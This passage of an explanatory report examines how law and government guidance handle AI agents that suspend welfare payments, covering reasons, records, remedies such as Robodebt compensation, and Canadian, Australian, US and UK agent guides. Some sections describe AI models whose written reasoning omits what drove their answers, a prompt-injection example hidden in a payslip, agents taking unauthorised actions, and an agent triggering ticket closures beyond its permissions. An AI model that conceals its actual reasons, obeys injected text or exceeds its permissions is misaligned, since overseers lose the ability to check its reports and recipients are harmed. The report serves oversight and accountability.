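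The GDPR's specific right to this information mainly helps people subject to solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further in one respect, because it applies to decisions taken "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if an official made the final choice. A person who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the agency for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements. The article doesn't apply where EU law already provides the same right. It also depends on the Act's postponed high-risk rules, so a benefit recipient probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

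### Australia's new privacy-policy duties

Australia's new duties are much weaker. They begin on 10 December 2026 and apply to federal agencies and most larger companies. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), from the federal privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, sets out three conditions:

1. An organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one.
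2. The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.
3. The program uses personal information about that person.

If all three are met, the organisation's privacy policy must list the kinds of personal information the program uses, the kinds of decisions it makes alone, and the kinds it contributes to. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*, the duties cover decisions made from 10 December, even if the program was using the data before then.

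The second half of the first condition can cover an agent's intermediate steps. Something is substantially related to a decision if it is a key factor in helping a human decide, and directly related if it has a direct connection with the decision. The regulator gives the example of a spreadsheet that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline, when staff rely on the score to choose whom to call back first. A spreadsheet that only calculates someone's age from their date of birth would not qualify.

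By that test, the benefit-review agent's inference at step 2 is covered even if an official approves the suspension. Reading the file at step 1 probably isn't covered by itself, although the policy would still have to mention the tax data. The email at step 3 is harder to classify because it looks like ordinary correspondence, but a missing reply leads to the suspension.

The regulator, the OAIC, announced its guidance on 30 September in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, the duties can still apply when a person makes the final decision, depending on how much that person relies on the software and whether they can override it. Using AI to summarise a document generally doesn't trigger the duties unless the summary substantially informs a significant decision, as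 an agent's summary of a benefits file easily could.

Under this wording, "making a decision" includes failing to make one, so the duties could cover a claim that lapses after an agent repeatedly asks for documents and never decides it.

However, the agency only has to describe kinds of decisions. One sentence, such as "We use software to identify possible overpayments and suspend payments", could cover every suspension for years. These provisions don't require the agency to notify the recipient, answer her questions or let her contest the result. Since 1 July 2026, Western Australia has required organisations covered by its own privacy law to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain on request how they use the automation, and let people ask for a human to intervene.

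An agent could also make a privacy policy inaccurate. If the agent can search a whole file, it might use a medical letter even though the policy mentions only earnings and contact details. The agency would have to list everything the agent can read or restrict its access.

Federal agencies have not been very open so far. In October 2025 the OAIC checked the websites of 23 agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so in the material they must publish under freedom-of-information rules. Another two were probably automating decisions without disclosing it there, and the OAIC couldn't tell whether the other 17 were using their authority.

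### The right to written reasons

Older statutes give Australians a better chance of learning why an agency decided against them. Under section 13 of the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act, someone entitled to challenge a decision can usually ask for a written statement. It must set out the findings on material questions of fact, refer to the evidence for them and give the reasons for the decision. The agency generally has 28 days to respond. People who can seek merits review have a similar right under the Administrative Review Tribunal's statute.

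These rights apply only if there is a decision. The recipient probably couldn't demand separate reasons for the agent's inference, but a statement of reasons for the suspension would have to include it as a finding of fact. If a court followed *Pintarich* and held that no official had decided to suspend her payment, the agency might argue that it had no decision to explain and so owed her no reasons, even though her payment had stopped.

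### Why an agent makes reasons harder to give

With a conventional program, even an unlawful one like Robodebt, an agency can explain an outcome by applying the program's rules to the person's data. An agent chooses its own steps, so its instructions don't show what it did in a particular case.

The evidence also comes from several systems. The benefits agency may know that the tax authority recorded a payment of $2,400 in February, but not whether it was wages for that month. If the tax authority later corrects the record, an agency that kept no copy may be unable to show what the agent saw.

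Running the case again might not give the same result. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Even with this turned off, the way a server groups requests can cause tiny rounding differences that lead to different text. In September 2025, researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab sent the model Qwen3-235B the same request 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the software to remove the effect of grouping, all 1,000 answers were identical, although the model ran more slowly. An agency that hosts its own model could do the same, but one that rents a model over the internet depends on the supplier to do so.

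### What could serve as a record

An agency therefore has to collect the material for its reasons while the agent works. It could keep four kinds of record.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | What the agent did, when, and whether anyone approved it | Why it chose those actions |
| Versions and instructions | Which model, prompts, permissions and rules were in use | How they affected this case |
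| Copies of the evidence | What the agent had in front of it | Which parts made a difference |
| The model's written reasoning | The explanation the model produced as it worked | Whether that explanation reflects what drove the outcome |

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" to the official record that American courts review. The dossier would document each AI system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. One dossier could serve thousands of cases, which would keep the cost down, but it couldn't show why an agent suspended a particular payment.

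Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology standards for federal agencies, requires them to explain how AI agents make decisions. Its addendum on agents suggests having the model write out its reasoning, for example by prompting it to "think step-by-step", and keeping that record. It also recommends recording prompts, inputs and outputs throughout the agent's work. If the reasoning might expose personal or sensitive information, an agency can use a separate, auditable explanation of the decision.

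Of the four records, only the written reasoning reads like an official's reasons, so agencies will be tempted to copy it into their letters. Some suppliers show customers only a summary of that reasoning, and a letter based on the summary is even further removed from what the model did.

### Does the written reasoning reflect what drove the outcome?

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a claim that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation may still omit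 what influenced the answer.

A second experiment from 2025, by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, used no hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and then whether B is longer than A. GPT-4o-mini answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, in 13% of pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode did so in 0.04%. The equivalent in a benefits agency would be two recipients with the same facts getting opposite decisions, with equally convincing letters explaining them.

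Other results are more encouraging. The evaluation organisation METR repeated the hint experiment with hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing, and the written reasoning almost always showed that the models had used the hints. OpenAI researchers reported in December 2025 that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught much more misbehaviour than one that saw only the model's actions and answers.

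Written reasoning is therefore useful for finding errors, but an agency shouldn't treat it as proof of why a payment stopped. The risk is greatest when a factor can influence the model without written working, as a recipient's name or poor spelling could. The model probably couldn't calculate several months' earnings without writing out the steps. All the models in the first two experiments are several generations old, so the percentages may not apply to an agency's own agent.

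The agency can run a similar test itself. Suppose it runs the recipient's case 50 times and the agent suspends her payment in 45 of them. It then changes one fact, so that she received the earnings before her claim began, and the agent suspends her payment in only three. That is good evidence that the timing of the earnings mattered, whatever the model wrote. If changing only her surname also sharply reduced the number of suspensions, the agency would have found that her surname affected the decision, a reason that would not have appeared in any letter. The results of these what-if tests are close to what the Court of Justice suggested telling people.

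### Do officials explain themselves any better?

Officials often write their reasons afterwards too. Under section 13 an official might not write any reasons down until someone asks for them, weeks after the decision. People are also unreliable judges of their own motives. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Miles Turpin and colleagues found something similar in 2023 when they showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their explanations gave other reasons.

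This is a good answer to anyone who would ban agents because their explanations are imperfect. Much of the value of reasons doesn't depend on whether they describe what went on in the decision-maker's mind. If a letter gives the evidence and the legal test, the recipient can check whether the evidence is true and whether it satisfies the test, even if the official actually made the decision because of a bad mood.

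But an agency still has to find out what its agent did. An Australian statement is supposed to give the reasons that operated at the time of the decision, and the European test requires the principles actually applied. An official will often remember the case, but a model asked afterwards why it suspended a payment produces new text, which may have little connection with the earlier run. However, an agency can give an agent the same file 50 times with one fact changed, which it can't do with an official, so it can test an agent's stated reasons more thoroughly than a person's.

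### A sample notice for the suspension

A letter about step 4 could read like this. The dates and amounts are invented.

> We suspended your benefit on 12 March. An AI agent made this decision, and no official reviewed it first. Tax records show that an employer paid you $2,400 on 3 February. You had not declared any earnings for that period. On 20 February we emailed you to ask for payslips by 6 March. We have no record of a reply. The agent concluded that you probably had undeclared earnings. The law allows us to suspend your payment in this situation but does not require us to. The agent found nothing in your file to suggest that a suspension would cause you hardship. We would not have suspended your payment if the $2,400 was for work you did before your claim began. If it was, or if losing this payment will cause you hardship, you can call us. An official can review the decision and restart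 your payment.

The action log can support the whole first paragraph if it records approvals as well as actions. With copies of the tax record and the email, it can also support the second. The log should show which address the agent used and whether the message bounced, because "no record of a reply" would be misleading if the recipient never received the request.

The letter's third paragraph is harder to support. The log can show that the agent recorded a conclusion about earnings, but lawyers have to confirm the statement about the law. The sentence about hardship is the weakest in the letter. The log might show that the agent opened every document in the file, but only the agent's written reasoning would suggest that it considered hardship, and that reasoning might be wrong.

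The first sentence of the last paragraph describes what would have happened on different facts, so a log of one case can't support it. The agency could support it with repeated tests, but 45 suspensions against three would justify "probably would not" at most. A better option would be a fixed rule outside the model that blocks a suspension when the earnings predate the claim. The sentence would then be true whenever the system had the right dates.

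The same approach would help with the other reasons. The software could block a suspension until the agent had recorded the earnings, their source, the period they covered and proof that the request had reached the recipient. Each condition would then help explain the suspension, because the payment would have continued without it. Hardship is harder to reduce to a checklist, so an official should decide that part and write the reasons.

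A later letter about the debt at step 5 would need its own findings. The agency would have to show which fortnights the earnings covered and how it worked out the overpayment. The statement "We suspended your payment because of undeclared earnings" isn't evidence that the recipient owes $2,400.

If a claim lapses through a series of small delays, the agency may never be required to send the claimant a letter. It could have the software write to her whenever a payment is about to stop for any reason, and list what the agent has asked for and received. She would then learn of the problem while she could still send another scan.

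## Who answers for an agent's mistakes, and can its actions be undone?

Suppose the recipient gets the suspension letter and can prove that the $2,400 was back pay. The agency must correct the mistake, whichever person or company caused it. It can restart her payment in minutes, but it may struggle to repair the harm done while she had no money, or to find other people whose back pay the agent misread.

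### Who is responsible in law

An agency usually stays responsible when it shares the work with others. In Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, private employment service providers can record demerits and suspend payments. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) still has overall responsibility for the programme.

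If a statute nominates an office-holder as responsible for the agent's decisions, that person won't normally pay for the recipient's losses personally.

An official who approves a suspension carelessly may face discipline, but the recipient would find it hard to sue them for misfeasance in public office, the claim for abuse of power. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach explained that the official must know the act is unlawful or be recklessly indifferent to whether it is. The official must also intend the harm, know it is likely or be recklessly indifferent to the risk. An official who trusted an agent's summary would rarely meet that test. The less officials understand an agent, the harder misfeasance is to prove, unless they keep using it after clear warnings. Beach thought the Robodebt case was stronger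 from 2017, when the scheme's problems had become apparent. The parties settled, so no court decided whether any official had committed misfeasance.

The recipient doesn't need to prove bad faith to get her money back. The Robodebt class action began with claims for negligence and unjust enrichment (keeping money without a legal right to it).

The supplier may have built the part that failed, but its contract is with the agency. In the EU, the recipient could claim compensation from a supplier that processed her data for the agency, but only if the supplier broke its own data protection duties or acted against the agency's instructions. The agency might recover some of its costs under the contract if it can show what went wrong. That may be difficult because commercial licences often leave a model's design and training data under the supplier's control, as The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary”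 Intelligence* points out.

The agency can therefore be liable for a mistake that no individual understood. Suppose the agent started misreading back pay after the supplier updated its language model. The supplier's engineers know little about benefits law. The officials who wrote the agent's instructions tested them on the old version. The official who approved the suspension saw a summary that mentioned undeclared earnings, and the department's head saw only monthly totals. The recipient can still get her money back, but nobody knows enough to explain the mistake to her or to prevent the next one. An agency could reduce this risk by putting one official in charge of the whole process, with access to the logs and test results and the authority to stop the agent.

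### What each remedy can change

The table shows the main remedies for someone in Australia. People in the EU can also complain about how an agency uses their data, and the regulator there can order the agency to correct it.

| Remedy | What it can do | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Another official can change the decision | The recipient |
| Merits review | A tribunal can replace the decision | The recipient, normally after internal review |
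| Judicial review | A court can set aside an unlawful decision, and normally sends it back to the agency | The recipient, generally within 28 days |
| Ombudsman investigation | The Ombudsman can find fault and recommend changes, but can't overturn a decision | Someone affected, or the Ombudsman |
| Compensation scheme | The agency can pay for losses that back pay doesn't cover | The recipient |
| Data protection complaint | The regulator can investigate and require the agency to put a breach right | The recipient, or the regulator |

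Services Australia aims to explain a decision within 14 days of a request. A formal internal review usually takes up to 49 days, according to YourLifeChoices, a website for older Australians. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *ART Caseload Report* (2026) gives a median time of ten weeks in July 2026 for disputes about payments from Centrelink, the welfare service that Services Australia runs. The tribunal changed the decision in 24% of these disputes. Someone whose two reviews took 49 days and ten weeks would wait 17 weeks in total and could miss eight fortnightly payments.

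Some people wait much longer. *An Australian's Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes a man who was granted an unemployment payment in July 2025 and lost it two days later. The tribunal decided his case almost a year after that. In Britain, challenging a decision on the disability benefit PIP takes about 11 months on average, according to the advice site Benefits and Work.

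Delay can also reduce what a successful challenge is worth. AustLII's *Social security appeals process*, which describes the tribunal's predecessor, explains that if someone appealed more than 13 weeks after receiving a decision, a new decision could take effect only from the date of the appeal. Services Australia also warns that a late request for internal review can limit back payment. Suppose an agent cut someone's benefit by $40 a fortnight, and she took six months to realise it was a mistake and appeal. Under the 13-week rule, she could win the appeal but not recover the $520 she had already lost.

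Courts are usually slower, and an appeal to the Federal Court isn't free. An ombudsman's investigation can help many people at once, but it doesn't give them any money in the meantime. The Ombudsman announced the investigation of the compliance system in February 2025 and published the two reports that August and December. Compensation normally comes last. In *Claim compensation from us*, Services Australia tells people to use their appeal rights first and warns that it may not be able to consider a claim until it has finished a formal review.

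A data protection complaint is most useful for correcting false records. Under the GDPR, an agency generally has a month to respond to a correction request, and a regulator should inform a complainant of the progress or outcome of their complaint within three months. Neither deadline guarantees that a suspended payment will restart.

### Undoing the agent's actions

If a tribunal sets aside the suspension, the agency must pay the recipient what she was entitled to. But the order doesn't automatically correct every system that acted on the mistake, so a debt collector may keep collecting until someone tells it to stop.

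The table goes backwards through the agent's steps, assuming that the recipient owed nothing.

| Step | What the agency can reverse | What it can only compensate | What nobody can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Refers the debt for recovery | It can recall the debt and refund any money collected | Bank fees, or interest on a loan she took out to pay | The stress of the collector's calls |
| 5. Records a debt | It can reduce the debt to zero and correct her file | Losses that followed when another body relied on the debt | The time she spent believing that she owed it |
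| 4. Suspends the payment | It can restart the payment and pay the arrears | Late fees, moving costs or the cost of treating an illness | The loss of her home, or lasting damage to her health |
| 3. Emails a request for payslips | It can withdraw the request, but not the email | The cost of obtaining old payslips | A stranger or her employer learning that she receives benefits |

The agency should start with step 6 so that the collector doesn't take more money while officials correct the file. It must also go back as far as step 2. If the finding of undeclared earnings remains in the file or in the agent's long-term memory, the agent could find the same mismatch next month and suspend the payment again.

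Software can usually cancel a database change cleanly only before other programs have used it. After that, engineers use compensating transactions, new actions that offset earlier ones, such as a refund for a payment. An agency could require a tested offsetting action for each of the agent's tools. This would fit the advice in newer guides to plan for recovery before launch. An email has no proper offsetting action, so the software should check the address and contents before sending it.

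The agency also needs to know where its data went. Under the GDPR, an organisation that corrects personal data must tell everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Under Australian privacy law, an agency must take reasonable steps to tell other organisations about a correction, but only if the person asks, and that person may not know which organisations received the data. An audit of Services Australia found that it had published only 13 of its 32 data-matching protocols (documents that describe how it compares records), according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*.

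When harm can't be reversed, a short delay before acting may help more than any later remedy. The Ombudsman recommended that DEWR and Services Australia review automatic suspensions in the Penalty Zone and ideally give people five days to reconnect or explain before their payment stops. The benefit-review agent could use a similar delay.

### Repairing the unlawful cancellations

The Ombudsman's second report on the Targeted Compliance Framework examined how DEWR tried to repair its mistakes. The 985 unlawful cancellations affected 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but an average of 16% of people using the employment service over most of the same period. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

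DEWR first contacted the people affected in June 2025, 11 months after it paused the cancellations. Its staff reviewed each case and offered compensation only if they thought the person would have kept the payment if an official had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December they had recommended 651 compensation payments worth $936,124.80, and 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each.

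People who got no offer could send more information, and 54 did. Anyone with further losses, such as interest on a loan, had to make a separate claim under the government's scheme for defective administration. DEWR's first letter didn't give the date of the cancellation or the reason for it, and its final letter to people who would be paid didn't give the amount.

The Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. DEWR had made the errors, yet people had to find evidence from as much as three years earlier to challenge a refusal or claim their other losses. DEWR reviewed each case because the scheme pays only for harm that someone actually suffered, and some of these people might have lost their payments anyway. But nobody had considered their circumstances at the time, and an official can't reliably work out years later what the decision would have been. Since DEWR had caused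 this uncertainty, they should have had the benefit of the doubt.

DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it and designed a different process for a second, larger group. This group includes people whose payments the system cancelled too early, between December 2020 and December 2025, for not meeting a reconnection requirement. In October 2026, DEWR began inviting people to claim and resumed cancellations for missed reconnection requirements. Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026) puts the number of people invited at more than 50,000.

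The new process requires much less evidence. In its *Principles of compensation*, DEWR acknowledges that it was at fault and promises to invite people to claim if it is unsure whether they are eligible. People can claim all their losses at once. According to DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, a written statement is usually enough to claim the missed payments. Extra losses of up to $250 in total also need little evidence. The scheme doesn't cover stress or humiliation unless it is connected to a personal injury. DEWR aims to decide claims within 90 days.

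In one respect, though, people have to do more under the new process. DEWR paid many people in the first group their missed income support without requiring a claim, but someone in the second group who misses the email gets nothing unless they find out about the scheme and apply.

### Robodebt's refunds and settlements

According to the Federal Court's 2026 judgment, the government recovered about $751 million in unlawful Robodebts from about 381,000 people. It refunded money, reduced debts to zero, and also paid about $112 million under a class action settlement that the court approved in 2021.

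The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers hadn't seen, including evidence of what officials had known. Two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied to appeal against the first settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to a new one worth up to $548.5 million, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026. The money consists of:

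- $475 million in compensation, from which the company that funded the case receives $35 million
- $13.5 million for legal costs
- up to $60 million for running the scheme.

Most people who had money taken for averaged debts can receive a fixed $1,750 without proving loss. Those who paid nothing, or whose recalculated debt was at least as much as they had paid, can receive $1,000 if they show that the false debt harmed them. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment and could receive up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness, plus other amounts. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. Beach said no amount of money could be adequate for the suffering.

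People had to register by 6 March 2026, or by 15 May if they were late, although the first settlement had required no registration. About 34.4% registered. The judge didn't treat this rate as a sign of support or dissatisfaction, and noted that many of those affected probably struggle with any kind of bureaucracy. Any leftover compensation returns to the government.

According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments after individual assessments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

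Compensation can itself lead to errors in connected systems. The government promised laws to stop the Robodebt settlement from being taxed, reclaimed or counted as income that reduces someone's benefit, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. An agent that checks for undeclared income would also need to recognise these payments, or it could suspend someone's benefit because the government had compensated them.

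### Who should search for similar mistakes?

Most remedies begin only when the person harmed complains. One reason is that only the recipient knows whether she borrowed $500 from her sister or paid a late fee, and the agency has a duty not to spend public money on losses that never happened. Another is that an unexpected letter about an old suspension can be distressing, or dangerous if a violent former partner opens it.

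People can complain only if they know something went wrong, and those who manage to complain aren't necessarily those who lost the most. The agency caused the error and has the records. A successful complaint usually corrects only one case, as the early tribunal rulings against Robodebt did, so the agency can keep running a faulty system and repay only those who object.

An agency sometimes has a reason to require applications even when it already knows who may be eligible. Services Australia's Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme offers up to $600 for each debt affected by another invalid method, which spread earnings evenly over the days of a pay period. The agency's website can show people their eligible debts, but they must still apply by 29 January 2027. Anyone who accepts the money gives up the right to sue over the method's use in that debt, so the agency shouldn't accept on their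 behalf. But it could send each person with an eligible debt a specific offer instead of waiting for them to apply.

Searching for errors may cost less than it seems. Suppose the benefit-review agent has suspended 20,000 payments, 500 of them wrongly, and each mistake cost someone $1,200. If officials earning $60 an hour spend ten minutes on each case, the search takes about 3,300 hours and costs $200,000. It finds $600,000 that the agency owes people. If only a third of those affected would have complained, the agency would have kept $400,000 of that without the search.

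The search would be less worthwhile if mistakes were rarer or smaller. An agent's inconsistency makes the search harder. The agency could start with cases that share something with a known mistake, such as the same model version, a lump sum in the tax data or an email that bounced. It should also check a random sample of the rest, and widen the search if it finds errors there.

The fairest arrangement is for the agency to find the people affected and repay what its records show it owes them, without waiting for them to apply. They would then need to claim only for losses missing from those records. For the recipient whose earnings were back pay, the agency would pay the missed benefit automatically, and she could then claim the late fee on her rent.

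## What do the new government guides on agents add?

No remedy can undo everything an agent does, so it matters what an agency lets the agent do. Governments have recently begun to publish guides on this for public bodies. Britain's Government Digital Service published the first articles on agents in its technical series *AI Insights* in April 2025. Digital NSW published its *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) for New South Wales agencies that October, and Canada and Australia have since published fuller national guides. An American memorandum from 2025 covers some of the same issues because it applies to "actions" as well as decisions, although it wasn't written with agents in mind.

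### Canada's two principles

The Government of Canada adds two principles for agents to its existing advice on AI. Bounded autonomy limits what an agent can do, and recoverability limits the damage when something goes wrong.

Under bounded autonomy, a department gives the agent only the data, tools and permissions it needs for its task. The agent runs at a labelled permission level, such as "read only" or "draft only", and shows its users a short list of what it can and can't do. Read-only access is the default where possible. If one step requires the agent to send or change something, the department adds that permission for that step alone. Each agent has a named owner, who stays accountable when the agent acts by itself. If the owner leaves, the department has to pause the agent, shut it down or give it a new owner.

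The strictest control covers changes of state, meaning changes to what a system holds or has done. The guide's examples are sending, publishing, approving, spending and updating records. A person should confirm each such action first, unless its expected impact is "demonstrably low" and it is trivial to reverse.

Recoverability means officials can pause the agent, stop it and return the system to a safe state. The off switch must be outside the agent. The log must be in a system the agent can't alter, because an agent that made a mistake could otherwise damage the evidence of it. If the agent's actions can't be fully undone, the department should use previews and approvals, and its lawyers should consider whether an agent is appropriate at all.

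Under the advice on logs, departments should record which tool the agent used, when it did so, the outcome and the type of information it passed to the tool. They should keep the actual values only when oversight, security or programme integrity requires it. This protects privacy, but a log showing only that the agent entered "an amount" would hardly help a benefits recipient who disputes a debt of $2,400. A benefits department should therefore treat oversight as a reason to keep the actual amount.

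The guide also covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document to change an agent's behaviour. For example, someone could hide an instruction in a payslip to close a review. Departments should have agents treat outside text as information to analyse, never as instructions to follow. The agent could then consider a recipient's letter about her hospital stay, but it wouldn't obey an instruction in the letter to cancel her debt.

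### The agent that closed tickets

One of the Government of Canada's two case studies concerns an agent that sorts requests from the public and drafts replies. In the first of the guide's two versions of the story, the agent's actions start causing the ticketing software to close cases automatically during a surge in requests. Some people receive incomplete service, and staff have to reopen their cases.

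In the second version, the team has prepared. The agent is in "draft only" mode, so it can't send replies or change a ticket's status. If it attempts or triggers a closure, it pauses automatically and alerts the team. Staff have a one-click stop button and have already tested a simple way to reopen tickets. A surge again leads the agent to trigger closures, but the team notices immediately and reopens the affected cases.

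Only some of the design worked, although the government presents this as a success for careful design. The agent had no permission to change a ticket's status, but tickets closed anyway. The alarm and the tested repair limited the harm. This is a good argument for having both principles, and for testing how connected software responds to each action an agent is allowed to take.

The case study is also an easy one, because reopening a ticket repairs most of the harm. If a benefit-review agent changed an address and the payment system then stopped someone's payments, the alert would have to come before the next payment was due. The case study is hypothetical too, so it can't show how well these controls work in practice.

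### Australia's addendum

Australia's guide is an addendum to the federal government's technical standard for AI, which covers how agencies build, buy and run AI systems. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced the addendum on 4 June. The guide divides its criteria into things agencies "must" do and things they "should" do.

The Digital Transformation Agency says agencies must make a human accountable for an agent's decisions, even when the agent makes them by itself over several steps. The measures it suggests include keeping records that connect each outcome to the agent's actions. Agencies must also have a human either approve the agent's actions ("in the loop") or supervise them live ("on the loop"). Agencies should be able to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

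The Digital Transformation Agency's design criteria require agencies to give each agent its own identity and only the access it needs, and to plan for kill switches and fail-safes such as automatic rollbacks. Agencies must also define the order of the agent's tasks, which would limit its freedom to choose what to do next. A benefits agency could set the order so that no suspension happens until the software has confirmed that the recipient got the request for payslips.

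The Digital Transformation Agency also says that agencies must confirm their data is good enough for an agent's level of autonomy before taking the agent past the early design or experimental stages. This test is useful for the benefit-review agent. An annual earnings total may be good enough for flagging a file to an official, but Robodebt showed that it isn't good enough for raising a debt.

Agencies "should" set up an orchestration layer and rules for an agent's memory, but neither is required. The rules should cover what the agent may store, for how long, how to delete it and what happens when two memories conflict. For example, if the tax authority corrects a recipient's record but the agent still has a note that she hid earnings, a good rule would make the agent discard the note. The Digital Transformation Agency says agencies "must" evaluate how agents use their memory, including how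 well they update it.

The guidance on approvals is also weaker than in Canada. Agencies "should", rather than "must", maintain approvals for high-impact tools and make sure that an agent can't bypass them. An agency could therefore meet every "must" about oversight by having a supervisor monitor the agent without approving any of its actions, which is weak protection when an agent takes several actions a second.

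### How binding is "agencies must"?

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* describes itself as "best practice guidance", but also says that agencies using AI agents "are expected to apply" it. The parent standard has a similar status. The Australian Government Architecture, a federal website on technology standards, calls it "a set of practices", and GovTech Review's *DTA releases new AI technical standard* reported that agencies were "encouraged" to begin applying it. A separate AI policy does impose mandatory duties on federal agencies, such as naming accountable officials and publishing transparency statements.

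"Must" most likely marks what an agency has to do to meet the standard, but the word doesn't make the standard law. An agency that ignored the addendum might have to explain itself to an auditor or the Ombudsman, but a recipient couldn't get a court to set aside her suspension on that ground alone. Several criteria are also general statements followed by measures that an agency's work "may include", so two agencies could both claim to comply while doing very different things.

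### The American memorandum

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum numbered M-25-21, is a binding instruction to US federal agencies from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office. It defines high-impact AI as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, privacy and access to government services.

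The words "or actions" make it largely unnecessary to argue about which of an agent's steps is a decision. A suspension is an action even if no official reached a conclusion about it. The memorandum also presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for determining whether someone remains eligible for a benefit, detecting fraud or imposing penalties in a benefits programme. The benefit-review agent would almost certainly fall under this presumption.

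Vought also recognises risks where it isn't obvious that anything has happened, such as when AI "silently declines to take an action". An example is a claim that lapses because an agent never finishes processing it. However, the memorandum doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it wouldn't have covered an American equivalent of Robodebt.

For high-impact AI, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

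- test the system before launch
- complete an impact assessment, including a review by someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system
- monitor the system for harmful effects and unexpected changes
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

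Agencies had a year to put these in place, and since April 2026 they have had to stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply, with two exceptions. A small, short pilot is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, although the agency must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations. In principle, this could include the practice on human review and appeals. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

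The memorandum was still in force in late summer 2026. On 27 August, Kupor (2026), the director of the federal personnel office, told agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that the memorandum prevails over his own guidance if the two conflict. He considers an AI's output a "principal basis" for a decision if officials simply ratify it, but usually not if an official independently checks the underlying records and reaches their own conclusion.

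His guidance covers only hiring, but the same reasoning would apply to decisions about benefits. That reasoning gives agencies a good reason to take human review seriously, but it also means that an agency with thorough reviewers could avoid the duties to test and monitor its agent, even though the agent would still choose which cases the reviewers saw.

### What Britain has instead

The closest British equivalent is the *AI Insights* series of technical advice for departments. The Government Digital Service warns that complete autonomy can remove critical layers of human oversight. It also says that logging each change of state and each tool the agent uses should be "standard practice in any agentic system".

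The Government Digital Service has a separate article on agents that staff set up themselves with ordinary office software. It says these agents must not make critical decisions without human expert insight. A manager should approve each agent in writing before launch, and the organisation should list it in an inventory. These steps would help in the case of the team leader who turns a letter-drafting agent into one that investigates overpayments by adding a few sentences to its instructions.

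Security advice is developing faster. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, and has yet to publish formal guidance. The centre had also helped write the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint advice from agencies in five countries. Among other things, it suggests considering whether a repetitive process could be reduced or eliminated before giving it to an agent. For example, if employers reported the dates their staff worked as well as the amounts paid, ordinary software could recognise back pay and the benefits agency would need far fewer payslips.

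### The guides compared

| | Canada: guide on agents | Australia: addendum | US: M-25-21 | UK: *AI Insights* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Guidance, alongside the binding directive | Best practice that agencies "are expected to apply" | Binds federal agencies, but the public can't enforce it | Technical advice |
| Trigger | Using an AI agent | Exploring, developing or using agentic AI | AI output is a principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects | Building or using an agent |
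| Approval points | Before a change of state, unless it is low-impact and trivially reversible | Approval or live supervision, with approvals recommended for high-impact tools | None specified, but oversight must suit the use | Human expert input into critical decisions, and a manager's approval before launch |
| Logging | All actions, in a system the agent can't change | Records of actions and reasoning | Documentation, with traceability where possible | Changes of state and use of tools |
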